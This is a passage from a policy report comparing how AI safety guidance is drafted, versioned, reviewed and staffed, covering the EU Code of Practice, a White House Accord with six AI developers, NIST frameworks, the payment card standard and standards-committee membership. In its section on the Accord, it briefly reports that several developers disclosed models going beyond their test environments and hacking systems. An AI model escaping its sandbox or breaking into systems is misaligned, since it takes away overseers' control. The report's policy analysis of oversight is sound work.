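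The powers also put pressure on companies that stay outside the Code. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code. Other developers have to show by their own means that they comply with the Act, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's point by point, and they may receive more requests for information. The Code is therefore a reference point even for companies that reject it, as Britain's money-laundering guidance is for firms that depart from it.

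### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The first monitors a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems it shouldn't. The second is an internal team that checks whether those controls work. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

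A bank's compliance officer would find these arrangements familiar, but they lack the underlying guidance that banking has on how to test a model and what counts as effective challenge.

The Accord's signatories did respond quickly to events. The wording on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI between late July and September that their models had gone beyond their test environments. The EU's experts took nine months to write their text, but the Accord's signatories could move faster because they left the difficult details for later.

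According to Mascellino, the companies also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. This is the closest the Accord comes to creating a standing working group. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but the Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

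### The SI Force and its deadlines

The government's side of the arrangement is the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The force also decided to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

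On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House announced deadlines for the Accord's commitments. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan to implement technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said the companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

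An auditor normally checks a company against a standard, but the deadline for hiring the auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards. The board committees may meet on the day the standards are due, before anyone has had time to see whether the controls work. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

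The announced commitments do not specify who will write the standards. The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own, while the promise to meet regularly suggests that there will eventually be a common text. The White House did not commit the companies to using the same standards or to publishing them. It also made no one responsible for revising them, and the SI Force's 120 days will end about two weeks after the standards are due.

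Most of the six may have little new to write for the January deadline. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the whole EU Code and xAI has signed its safety chapter, so all four have already committed to keeping a framework with version numbers and annual reassessments. They could reuse that framework with parts of it renamed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the safety chapter might shape expectations of developers around the world, and reusing the frameworks in this way would be one example.

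Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, notes that the Accord also doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her example (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*) is an evaluator that accepts a narrow brief, tests controls it helped to design, and writes a favourable report. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but the criticism is fair, because two companies could both meet the December commitment with audits of very different quality.

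Prosecutors may push developers to do better. Also on 3 December, the Justice Department issued guidance on how it will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. According to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026), officials highlighted controls on agents, monitoring of real-time effects, and independent testing. A developer that expects prosecutors to read its internal standards has a reason to keep them current.

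### A standard that the public cannot read

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump told security agencies and the Treasury to "develop and maintain" a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Under a voluntary framework, developers give the government access to models up to 30 days before release.

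The agencies can update these tests as often as they like, and it makes sense to keep some of the contents secret, since a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers. But outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies are keeping the tests up to date. In September a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework. Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the order gave no role to CAISI, the NIST centre that was already testing models for safety. The agencies that learn most from early access therefore do not write the public guidance.

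### State laws

Three states have gone further than the federal government by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any materially changed version within 30 days, with reasons for the change. Anyone can therefore compare versions, whereas the EU's rule gives unredacted frameworks only to the AI Office.

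California's law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. These include a training threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The department can only advise, and the legislature has to pass any change. The procedure still addresses the problem that the EU's drafters raised, because it makes the department responsible for checking the threshold by a fixed date each year.

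New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, the first such duty in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In both states, the main way to change the requirements is to amend the law.

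| Arrangement | Who writes the text | Who reviews the text, and when |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, after public comment | AI Office, at least every two years; first review due by July 2027 |
| White House Accord | The White House and six companies; standards due 31 January 2027 | Nobody named, and no date |
| Federal tests of cyber capability | Security agencies and the Treasury | The same agencies, in secret |
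| California's SB 53 | The legislature; each developer writes its own framework | Department of Technology advises on definitions every year |

### A few rival companies with most of the knowledge

These arrangements differ from those in finance, cybersecurity and medical devices partly because there are so few developers. Thousands of American banks deal with the same regulators, so the model risk guidance would survive if one bank ignored it. If OpenAI or Google withdrew from the EU Code, the Code would no longer cover a large part of frontier AI development. The AI Act would still bind the company and the AI Office could still investigate it, whereas a company that left the Accord would face only whatever duties state and federal law already impose.

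The developers also know much more about the technology than the people overseeing them. A bank examiner sees many banks and can compare their methods, and the FDA reviews test results before a device goes on sale, but frontier developers have unreleased models that no outsider has used. The EU's best answer so far is to require developers to give the AI Office their full frameworks, including forecasts of when the next tier of risk will arrive. By comparing several competitors' forecasts, the office can see whether one company expects dangerous capabilities much sooner than the others, which no single developer could easily find out. The office needs staff who can judge the forecasts, which is why the drafters cared so much about hiring.

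Competition makes cooperation harder for AI developers than for Singapore's banks. The banks also compete, but they reveal little by describing how they test a chatbot, while a developer that describes its safeguards in detail may reveal what its next model can do. Competition may also affect the safeguards themselves, since under the marginal-risk clauses each company's caution may depend on what it believes the others are doing.

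Competition can also favour a common text. A developer that already pays for strict safeguards would gain if its rivals had to pay for them too, and it has an interest in exposing any that don't. That only works if the companies, or a regulator they all trust, can see each company's standards. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, but the six signatories of the Accord have not yet announced who will chair their meetings.

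## How does a reader know which version applies?

The EU's Code of Practice requires each developer to put a version number, a date and a changelog on its safety framework. Guidance for everyone else needs all three, because a shop or an auditor has to know which edition to follow on a given day.

### What a version number means

Many publishers number versions the way software developers do, raising the first number for a major revision and the second for a minor one. Some add a third number for small corrections. Errata are corrections of mistakes, such as a wrong cross-reference, that don't change what readers are expected to do. A retirement date is the day the publisher stops accepting an old version, and a transition period is the time when readers may use either the old version or the new one.

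NIST numbers its versions in several ways. Its AI Risk Management Framework has a decimal number, its catalogue of security controls is on "Rev. 5", and the November 2026 draft of its attack taxonomy has the year in its number, SP 2400-102e2026 (NIST). A year shows how old a text is, and a decimal shows roughly how much the publisher thinks it has changed. Neither is fully reliable. OWASP, for instance, published its 2025 list of risks in November 2024.

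A publisher can change a text without changing its number. NIST published Rev. 5 of *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) in September and updated it in December. The updated version's web address includes "upd1", but the document's number and permanent identifier stayed the same. Two companies whose contract cites "SP 800-53 Rev. 5" might therefore have different files in mind. That hardly matters for corrections, but it would if the update had added a control.

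### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary, covers every industry, and divides the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

NIST calls its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) a living document. NIST will change the first digit of the version number only for major revisions, which start a new "generation" of the framework and its companion documents, and will number minor revisions 1.1, 1.2 and so on. It promises a table listing the date and content of every change. NIST expects to review the framework with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028. It also planned to update the Playbook, a companion guide with suggested actions, twice a year to include readers' comments.

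Version 1.0 was still the only one available more than three years after its release. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page offers it for download under a notice that it "is being revised". The page also mentions a concept note from 7 April 2026, so the notice was still up after that date. It lists no version 2.0, final or draft.

AI Security Wire's *NIST Publishes AI RMF 2.0 with New Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a finished second version of the framework with new material on attacks and incident response, but NIST's own pages contradict this. AI Security Wire may have confused the framework with NIST's separate attack taxonomy. A company that relied on the article could waste weeks looking for a version that doesn't exist, or wrongly tell a customer that it complies with that version.

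NIST had a political reason to start the revision. The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, as NIST's *Executive Summary* page notes. The agency has not announced whether the result will be 1.1 or 2.0, and its numbering rule doesn't settle this because it doesn't define a major revision. Deleting a few phrases might seem minor to a bank but major to a social media company that based its misinformation policy on them.

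NIST has added to the framework in separate documents. It released a profile on generative AI in July 2024, and the April 2026 concept note proposes another on critical infrastructure. A company that said it followed "AI RMF 1.0" in 2023 may have been using quite different advice from one that says so now. NIST has set no transition period or retirement date for 1.0. That is reasonable for voluntary advice, but anyone who cites the framework in a law or contract has to decide when the old version no longer applies.

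### The payment card standard

The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) publishes the security standard for organisations that handle card data. It plans transitions between versions in much more detail than NIST does, because card networks enforce the standard through contracts.

The council published version 4.0 on 31 March 2022, after more than 200 organisations had sent over 6,000 comments across three years. According to PCI SSC's *Securing the Future of Payments* (2022), the council kept the previous version, 3.2.1, active until 31 March 2024. Once assessors had trained on the new version, a company could choose to be assessed against either one.

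The council gave companies still longer to meet most of the new requirements. In *PCI DSS v4.0 Part 3*, Sutcliffe (2023) counted 64, of which 53 applied to everyone and 11 to service providers. Only 13 took effect at once for companies using version 4.0. The other 51 became compulsory on 31 March 2025, three years after the standard was published. Sutcliffe, the council's head of standards, said on one slide that the dates would not change.

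The dates did not change, but the council published another version. According to PCI SSC's *Just Published* (2024), version 4.0.1 came out in June 2024 and replaced 4.0 at the end of that year.

| Date of assessment | Version a company could use | The 51 delayed requirements |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 to March 2024 | 3.2.1, or 4.0 once assessors had trained | Not yet compulsory |
| April to early June 2024 | 4.0 | Not yet compulsory |
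| Mid-June to December 2024 | 4.0 or 4.0.1 | Not yet compulsory |
| January to 30 March 2025 | 4.0.1 | Not yet compulsory |
| From 31 March 2025 | 4.0.1 | Compulsory |

A company's assessment also stays valid for its normal period even if the council retires the version it used, according to endoflife.date's *PCI-DSS*, a page maintained by volunteers. A shop that passed under version 3.2.1 in March 2024 did not have to be reassessed in April.

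The council called 4.0.1 a limited revision, with no new or deleted requirements. Most of the changes were corrections and clarifications, but one altered what companies had to do. The council restored version 3.2.1's wording on software patches, which applies the 30-day installation deadline only to critical vulnerabilities. The council's summary of changes was a better guide than the version number, because a security manager who took the third number to mean that only typing errors had been fixed would have missed this change.

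### The small shop's questionnaire

The council's trouble came from Self-Assessment Questionnaire A, a short form that accompanies the standard. Small merchants that outsource all their card handling can fill it in to show compliance. Two of the 51 delayed requirements were meant to prevent or detect scripts that criminals plant in a shop's checkout page to copy customers' card numbers.

On 30 January 2025, two months before those requirements took effect, the council removed them from the questionnaire. Malone (2025) explains in *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A* that companies had complained that the requirements were too complex. The merchant would instead confirm that its site was "not susceptible to attacks from scripts". Both requirements stayed in the standard itself. For two months the council's website carried two questionnaires,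 one valid until 31 March and the other from that date.

Merchants then asked how to confirm that they met the new criteria. The PCI Security Standards Council answered in *FAQ Clarifies New SAQ A Eligibility Criteria for E-Commerce Merchants*, published shortly before the deadline.

A shop owner who checked that the standard was still at 4.0.1 would have learned nothing about any of this. The owner needed the right revision of the questionnaire and the FAQ answer, and then had to ask the shop's bank, because the council leaves enforcement to the card brands and the banks that process payments. The questionnaire did have a good change log. PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ A r1* (2025) lists each revision with its date, the matching version of the standard, and what the council added or removed.

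Even with these faults, the council announces in advance when a text will stop applying, which few publishers of AI guidance do. In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, which promotes the author's own framework, Zietsman (2026) complains that AI governance documents default to "implicit permanent validity".

### Fixed and moving references in law

When legislators or regulators cite another organization's document, they can cite a particular edition, which will go out of date, or "the latest version", which lets the publisher change what the law requires.

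US federal agencies must choose a fixed edition when they make an outside standard part of a regulation, a practice called incorporation by reference. Agencies had done this in thousands of regulations by 2011, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). The agency must state the document's title, date and edition (eCFR). The approval covers only that edition, and "future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included", under a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) that is still in force.

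The rule protects the public's chance to object. An agency normally has to publish a proposed regulation and take comments before the regulation can bind anyone. If the regulation automatically followed every new edition of a standard, a private standards body could impose duties on thousands of companies without public comment.

The FDA's new quality rules for device makers incorporate the 2016 edition of ISO 13485. If ISO revises the standard, American manufacturers will still have to meet the 2016 text until the FDA amends its regulation, while customers elsewhere may ask for the new one. The restriction to a specific edition applies to regulations and not guidance, so the FDA can update a reference in its cybersecurity guidance much more easily.

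The EU also cites dated editions, but it has a routine for replacing them. The European Commission lists approved standards in the EU's Official Journal, and the law presumes that a company following a listed standard meets the requirements it covers. When the standards bodies publish a new edition, the Commission checks it before listing it. The old edition keeps its legal effect until the Commission changes the list, and the Commission can set a later end date to give companies time to switch. The AI Act relies on the same system, so a new edition of an AI standard will have no legal effect until the Commission has listed it.

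Some US states have used moving references, including Texas in its 2025 AI law. The law gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile, or with another recognised framework. If a White House order leads NIST to rewrite that profile, the terms of the defence will change without a vote in Texas. The effect is limited because companies can choose another framework and don't have to use the defence.

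A reference to the latest version of a document is harder to justify when the law imposes a duty. Many state constitutions restrict legislators from delegating their lawmaking power, and courts have sometimes struck down such references or read them as meaning the edition that existed when the law passed. If a court reads a statute that way, someone who sees "latest version" in it may have to look up an older one.

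Ohio's 2018 data protection law gave companies a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes conformed to the current version of a recognised framework, and it allowed them a year to adapt after each revision. The same rule applied to the payment card standard, but the card council gave companies two years to move to version 4.0. Between April 2023 and March 2024, an Ohio shop could therefore have passed its card assessment under version 3.2.1 and still lost its defence in court.

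### The price of change and the price of stale text

Each new version creates work even when the duties stay the same. Companies have to compare the texts, update their records and retrain staff, and a shop with five employees has to read as many pages as a chain with five thousand. Auditors need training and new forms. When the card council published version 4.0.1 in June 2024, it did not expect to have the matching report templates ready until the third quarter. The wait used up part of the six-month overlap between the old and new versions.

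In a long contract, the choice of version also affects who pays for updates. Suppose a hospital signs a five-year agreement requiring the supplier of an AI scheduling agent to follow NIST's framework. If the contract names version 1.0, the supplier can price the work, but the hospital may spend the later years with protections written before agents were common. If it says "as amended from time to time", the supplier takes on costs that nobody can estimate and will probably charge for the risk. A sensible compromise is to name the current version, give the supplier a fixed period to adopt the next one, and let either side renegotiate if the change is expensive.

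The harm from outdated guidance is harder to see, because it mostly falls on people who never read the document. A company following two-year-old advice on AI agents saves money until an agent sends a customer's records to a stranger. Publishers hear from companies that find a revision burdensome, as the card council did, but rarely from customers a revision would have protected. If publishers listen only to complaints about change, I expect them to revise guidance on fast-changing technology too seldom.

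Publishers can avoid much of the expense of a revision by updating explanations and examples without adding duties. The card council did this for AI in 2026, when it left the standard unchanged and issued a separate information supplement. *Just Published* (Malone, 2026) describes the supplement as covering both the use of AI in payment systems and defence against attackers who use it. In October, *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the supplement calls for a person to approve an AI agent's actions that involve cardholder data. Companies got advice without a transition period or a new round of forms. But a supplement adds no requirements, so a shop that meets the existing ones can let its agent act unsupervised and still pass its assessment. To make human approval compulsory, the council would have to revise the standard and give companies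 time to comply. Last time, it allowed three years for the hardest changes.

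## Who may take part?

Publishers of guidance hear mainly from the organisations that have to follow it, partly because of how the publishers choose members. A regulator can invite people, let anyone sign up, rely on a body that charges for membership, or reserve places for particular interests. Each method makes it easier for some people to attend than for others.

### How groups fill their seats

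Regulators tend to invite people they already deal with, which is why Singapore's MindForge consortium consists of financial firms and their partners. In Canada, the bank supervisor OSFI, the finance ministry, the central bank and a research institute brought together more than 50 people in October 2025 to discuss AI and financial stability. According to OSFI's *FIFAI II*, they came from the financial sector, supervisory bodies, universities and business. The list doesn't mention consumer groups, though the hosts held a separate workshop on consumer protection two weeks later. In a poll, 52% of participants supported new legislation to regulate outside suppliers of AI services. Banks that buy their AI can easily support such a law, but a group of AI suppliers would probably have voted differently.

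With open sign-up, which NIST used for its AI profile, the organiser does not choose who takes part. The group had more than 6,500 members, but joining is so easy that readers can infer little from that total about how many took an active part or who employs them. Few people can attend a three-hour online meeting on a Tuesday unless it is part of their job.

Companies and individuals usually take part in European standards work by paying to join a national standards body, such as AFNOR in France, and asking to join its delegation to the European committee. People who don't pay can still comment on a draft during the public enquiry (European Trade Union Confederation, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12*, 2025). By then, though, the committee has already settled on a full draft.

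Other bodies sort members by interest and limit each group's share. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, accredits the bodies that write American standards. Its rules require those bodies to distinguish at least producers, users and people with a general interest. No category should hold more than a third of the seats in a group that votes on a safety standard, or a majority in a group that votes on any other standard. If 30 people vote on a safety standard for hospital AI, at most ten should come from companies that make such AI.

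The limits depend on how the body classifies its members. A large technology company both makes AI and uses it, so it could plausibly ask to count as either a producer or a user. A consultant whose main client is an AI developer might register under general interest. The limits also apply to votes, but a smaller group usually writes the draft.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

US agencies must also follow balance rules when they ask a group for advice. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly out of concern that industry committees had private influence over officials. The Act requires an advisory committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in terms of the points of view represented and the work the committee has to do. The committee must normally announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. Its charter expires after two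 years unless the agency renews it, so an agency that wants a standing group must justify it regularly.

Unlike ANSI's rules, the Act sets no numerical limits. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether a judge can decide if a committee is fairly balanced. In practice the agency has a lot of discretion. The FDA, for instance, usually gives industry representatives on its advisory committees a seat but no vote.

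Agencies can lawfully talk to companies without following these rules. They can hold a workshop and collect individual opinions, as long as they don't ask the group for joint advice. They can attend a forum that somebody else runs, as the FDA does with its collaborative communities. A subcommittee can often do the detailed work in private if it reports to a parent committee that meets in public.

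The Act probably doesn't cover the regular meetings that the six signatories of the White House Accord have promised to hold, as long as they only write standards for themselves. If the SI Force set up those meetings to get joint recommendations, it might have to add other members and open the meetings to the public.

### The end of CIPAC

Congress also allowed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to exempt some committees from the Act altogether. DHS used this power to create the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), through which agencies could confer in private with the companies that run power grids, pipelines, hospitals and other essential services. According to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, each sector had a council of companies and a matching council of officials, which developed recommendations together. One of these, the health sector's council, published the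 *Joint Security Plan* for medical devices.

According to a commentary in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the exemption let the councils meet at short notice without announcing it publicly, choose members for their expertise instead of balancing points of view, and skip the Act's record-keeping rules. Their records were still subject to the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government documents.

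DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), dated 12 March, ended CIPAC under a presidential order to shrink the bureaucracy. It also abolished the department's AI Safety and Security Board, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had sat with state officials and civil rights leaders. According to Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025), security experts feared that companies and agencies would share less intelligence about threats without CIPAC.

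The oil and gas sector stopped sharing its cybersecurity working group's findings with the government until DHS restored legal protection, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the decision froze many meetings between agencies and infrastructure operators.

The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), came more than fifteen months later, in a notice of 1 July 2026. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* describes four types of council: for individual sectors, for threats that cross sectors, for industries and for regions. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, manages them and appoints members from industry, trade associations, state and local governments and elsewhere.

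ANCHOR-CI is exempt from the Advisory Committee Act, as CIPAC was, although CyberScoop presents the exemption as a key difference between them. The greater change may be CISA's control over appointments, and FDD concludes that ANCHOR-CI gives the government a larger role. The public still can't attend meetings, though CISA must post an agenda for each one, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals.

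The case for privacy is good when a pipeline company describes a flaw it hasn't yet fixed, but weaker when the company recommends what other companies should have to do. The councils do both: they discuss vulnerabilities and, according to a summary of the notice in Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026), give the secretary of homeland security group advice. DHS could keep the meetings about vulnerabilities closed and publish the recommendations with the names of the organisations behind them.

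ANCHOR-CI could also end as abruptly as CIPAC did. Congress allowed DHS to create such councils but never wrote CIPAC itself into law, so a secretary could abolish it with a notice. DHS set up the new councils the same way.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes standards for the AI Act, does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, tried to compile one from LinkedIn profiles and other online material. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. More than half the company representatives came from European firms, and nearly a quarter from American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

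The group also looked at three countries that publish the membership of their national AI committees. These committees matter because national bodies, not individual experts, vote on the European drafts.

| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (partial list) | 143 | 78, including 24 consultants | 23 | 13 |
| France | Not stated | More than half | 18% | 4% |
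| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About a fifth | 2 |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 | Not stated | Not stated |

Consultants may well be overrepresented in Corporate Europe Observatory's list of JTC 21 members, because they advertise their committee work to win clients and so are easier to find on LinkedIn than civil servants or trade union officials. The organisation acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every name, but it is too quick to conclude that there is no reason to think the self-reporting is biased. The national figures avoid this problem because they come from official lists, and they also show an industry majority.

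ANSI's limits provide a rough test, even though they don't apply in Europe. Company employees made up 38% of the 143, above the one-third limit for safety standards but below the majority limit for other standards. If the consultants counted as industry, the share would exceed both limits. The rules don't require consultants to say whom they represent, so even another member might not know which share is right.

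A large company can also join the standards body of every country where it has a branch, so its employees may turn up in several national delegations. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of people from seven countries who had voiced similar opinions and turned out to share a line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position agreed at home, but can still influence the discussion that produces it.

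The European Commission's account of the committee's membership changed between January 2025 and February 2026. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission accepted that industry made up the majority of the more than 200 registered members, and argued that technical standards need industry's knowledge. It also said civil society was far better represented than in work on other product safety laws. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee.

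The later figure comes from a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. Membership may have shifted as the committee grew to more than 300 experts (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). The figure may also depend on who answered, or on whether "independent" includes self-employed consultants. Outsiders can't check, because the results are on a platform that requires a login. A majority in the working groups would also not be a majority in the national bodies that vote.

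CEN and CENELEC sent the Ombudsman their own reply, which dealt with openness and gave no membership figures. Their rules keep working documents internal, but they said everyone else could comment during the public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

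Corporate Europe Observatory, which had brought the complaint, wanted the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups. The Commission objected that those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI. That is a strong argument against copying the rules in full, but it doesn't apply to publishing each member's employer or a consultant's clients. On disclosure, the Commission replied that somebody would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. The two bodies earn money by selling standards, and it's hard to see how a list of names would reduce their sales.

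The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiry on 25 November and found no maladministration. She judged that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still asked it to do more to improve openness, a request announced two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). For now, the public can't find out who is writing the standards unless the members choose to reveal it.

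### Paying for a seat

The membership fee is often the smallest expense. Experts on JTC 21 typically pay for their own travel and hotels, and an ETUC representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending meetings while gathering members' feedback was a full-time job. Someone from another non-profit spent nine months getting access to the documents. Some of the company experts had worked on standards for twenty years and knew the procedures thoroughly.

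These costs reduce the number of people who do the work. An official on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text, although such committees can have more than a hundred members. Membership counts may therefore understate the advantage of companies that can pay someone to attend full time.

Since 2012, EU law has tried to correct this by giving four interests public money and a right to take part in European standards work. The Commission reports average annual grants of €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. These total about €4.2 million and cover all standards, not only those on AI. None of the four groups can vote. Separate schemes, such as StandICT.eu, pay individual experts who need support, and other grants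 help to recruit people from universities, small firms and civil society.

The money has helped some of these organisations do more than attend meetings. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the AI Act. ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness. But a grant for standards in general doesn't guarantee that the recipient will take an active part in the AI work. ECOS receives more than twice as much as ETUC but mostly just monitors that work, perhaps because environmental issues are a smaller part of it.

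The funding has been less effective below and above the European level. The European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) found that eight of the fourteen member states that answered its survey had no office or contact person to help small firms, civil society or academics join national standards work. This is a serious weakness because the national bodies hold the votes. The four groups also have no automatic right to join the international committees of ISO and IEC, whose texts JTC 21 often takes as its starting point. A consumer representative estimated that attending both the European and international committees would require twice the resources.

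The European Commission's evaluation, published in June 2025, found that EU money covered most of the groups' costs. The groups still struggled with slow procedures, the cost of taking part, a lack of skills and uneven access at national level. In a later consultation document, the Commission still listed balanced participation among the system's major challenges.

The European Commission has proposed a new regulation on standards to replace the 2012 one, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an article for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. Lawmakers could use the new regulation to publish members' affiliations or give the funded groups a vote. A cheaper improvement would be to require every national body to name a contact person for newcomers.

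### Developers who stay away

Rules for balanced membership depend on companies wanting to take part, but regulators in Britain have had trouble getting some developers of personal AI agents to talk to them early. These agents act for an individual, for instance by shopping or managing an account.

Four regulators are responsible for different parts of the problem: the Competition and Markets Authority, the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Information Commission, which protects personal data. They coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In 2025 the forum invited developers, companies that use agents, lawyers, academics and civil society groups to give their views by 6 November, which required only an email.

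A year later, on 16 November 2026, the four regulators wrote jointly to the Chancellor and three other ministers. According to DRCF (2026), the letter reported on their work on personal agents and set out what they expect of firms that bring them to market. According to *Latest Agentic Score*, published the next day by Tom Loosemore (2026), a former government digital official, the regulators wrote that some firms had come to them early and constructively, but that engagement "has not been consistently early or open". The regulators have thus told ministers that voluntary contact isn't working reliably, just as companies such as Meta are offering agents to the public.

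Developers have understandable reasons to hold back. A company that describes an unreleased agent reveals its plans and may hear from four authorities with different concerns. DRCF's *Call for Views* warned that responses would count as sent to all four regulators and might be subject to freedom of information requests. American pipeline companies stopped sharing their findings for a similar reason when they lost CIPAC's protection. A confidential channel for unreleased products might bring developers in sooner, though the regulators would need to publish the resulting general advice.

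Developers also have less to lose by staying away than medical device makers do. The FDA can refuse to let a new device go on sale, so its manufacturer has to talk to the agency. No British regulator gives general approval to a personal agent before launch. The four regulators can demand information in some circumstances and take action if an agent breaks the law, but by then people are already using it.

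Some of the people affected are also missing. Loosemore points out that the four regulators focus mainly on consumers, and that agents will also deal with public services, for example by applying for a benefit on someone's behalf. He complains that no senior figure in government has published a position on this, and expects technology companies to set the terms if ministers wait.

The FCA published its page on agents in financial services a week after the letter. Firms that had talked to the FCA beforehand may have influenced the wording, while the others can only respond to the published page.

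## What happens to people who disagree?

Members of a working group can object, but they are not guaranteed an answer. Some groups record rejected objections without naming who raised them, and later readers depend on those records to learn what the drafters doubted. A few groups have to hear appeals.

### Comments and replies

NIST used the least demanding method for the 1,400 comments on its AI cybersecurity profile, summarising objections in discussion essays by theme rather than by author. Such summaries are quick to read and protect people who would rather not be identified, but readers can't tell whether a complaint came from forty hospitals or one software vendor.

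The FDA publishes the comments it receives, such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter on generative AI. Its rules require it to review comments on draft guidance but not to answer them. US courts do expect agencies to respond to significant comments on binding regulations. A company that objects to draft guidance has to compare the draft with the final text to guess whether the FDA agreed.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that writes mandatory standards for the power grid, publishes replies to comments on its standards. In its *Consideration of Comments* (2024), a drafting team responds to 73 submissions on a standard for detecting intruders inside utilities' computer networks. The document lists the contributors, about 160 people from about 102 companies, with their employers.

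Some replies record changes. For example, the team deleted the words "or unauthorized" from the main requirement and replaced "appropriate action" with "further action(s)". Other replies explain why the team refused a request, such as its decision not to write its own definition of "anomalous" network activity because it thought the Merriam-Webster dictionary's was good enough.

A published reply can still avoid the question. When the team asked whether the standard was a cost-effective way to meet its goal, its summary response repeated the compliance deadlines and pointed to a federal incentive scheme, but did not say whether the benefits justified the cost. Anyone can still see that the question went unanswered, which would be much harder to spot in a summary by theme.

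### Consensus and voting

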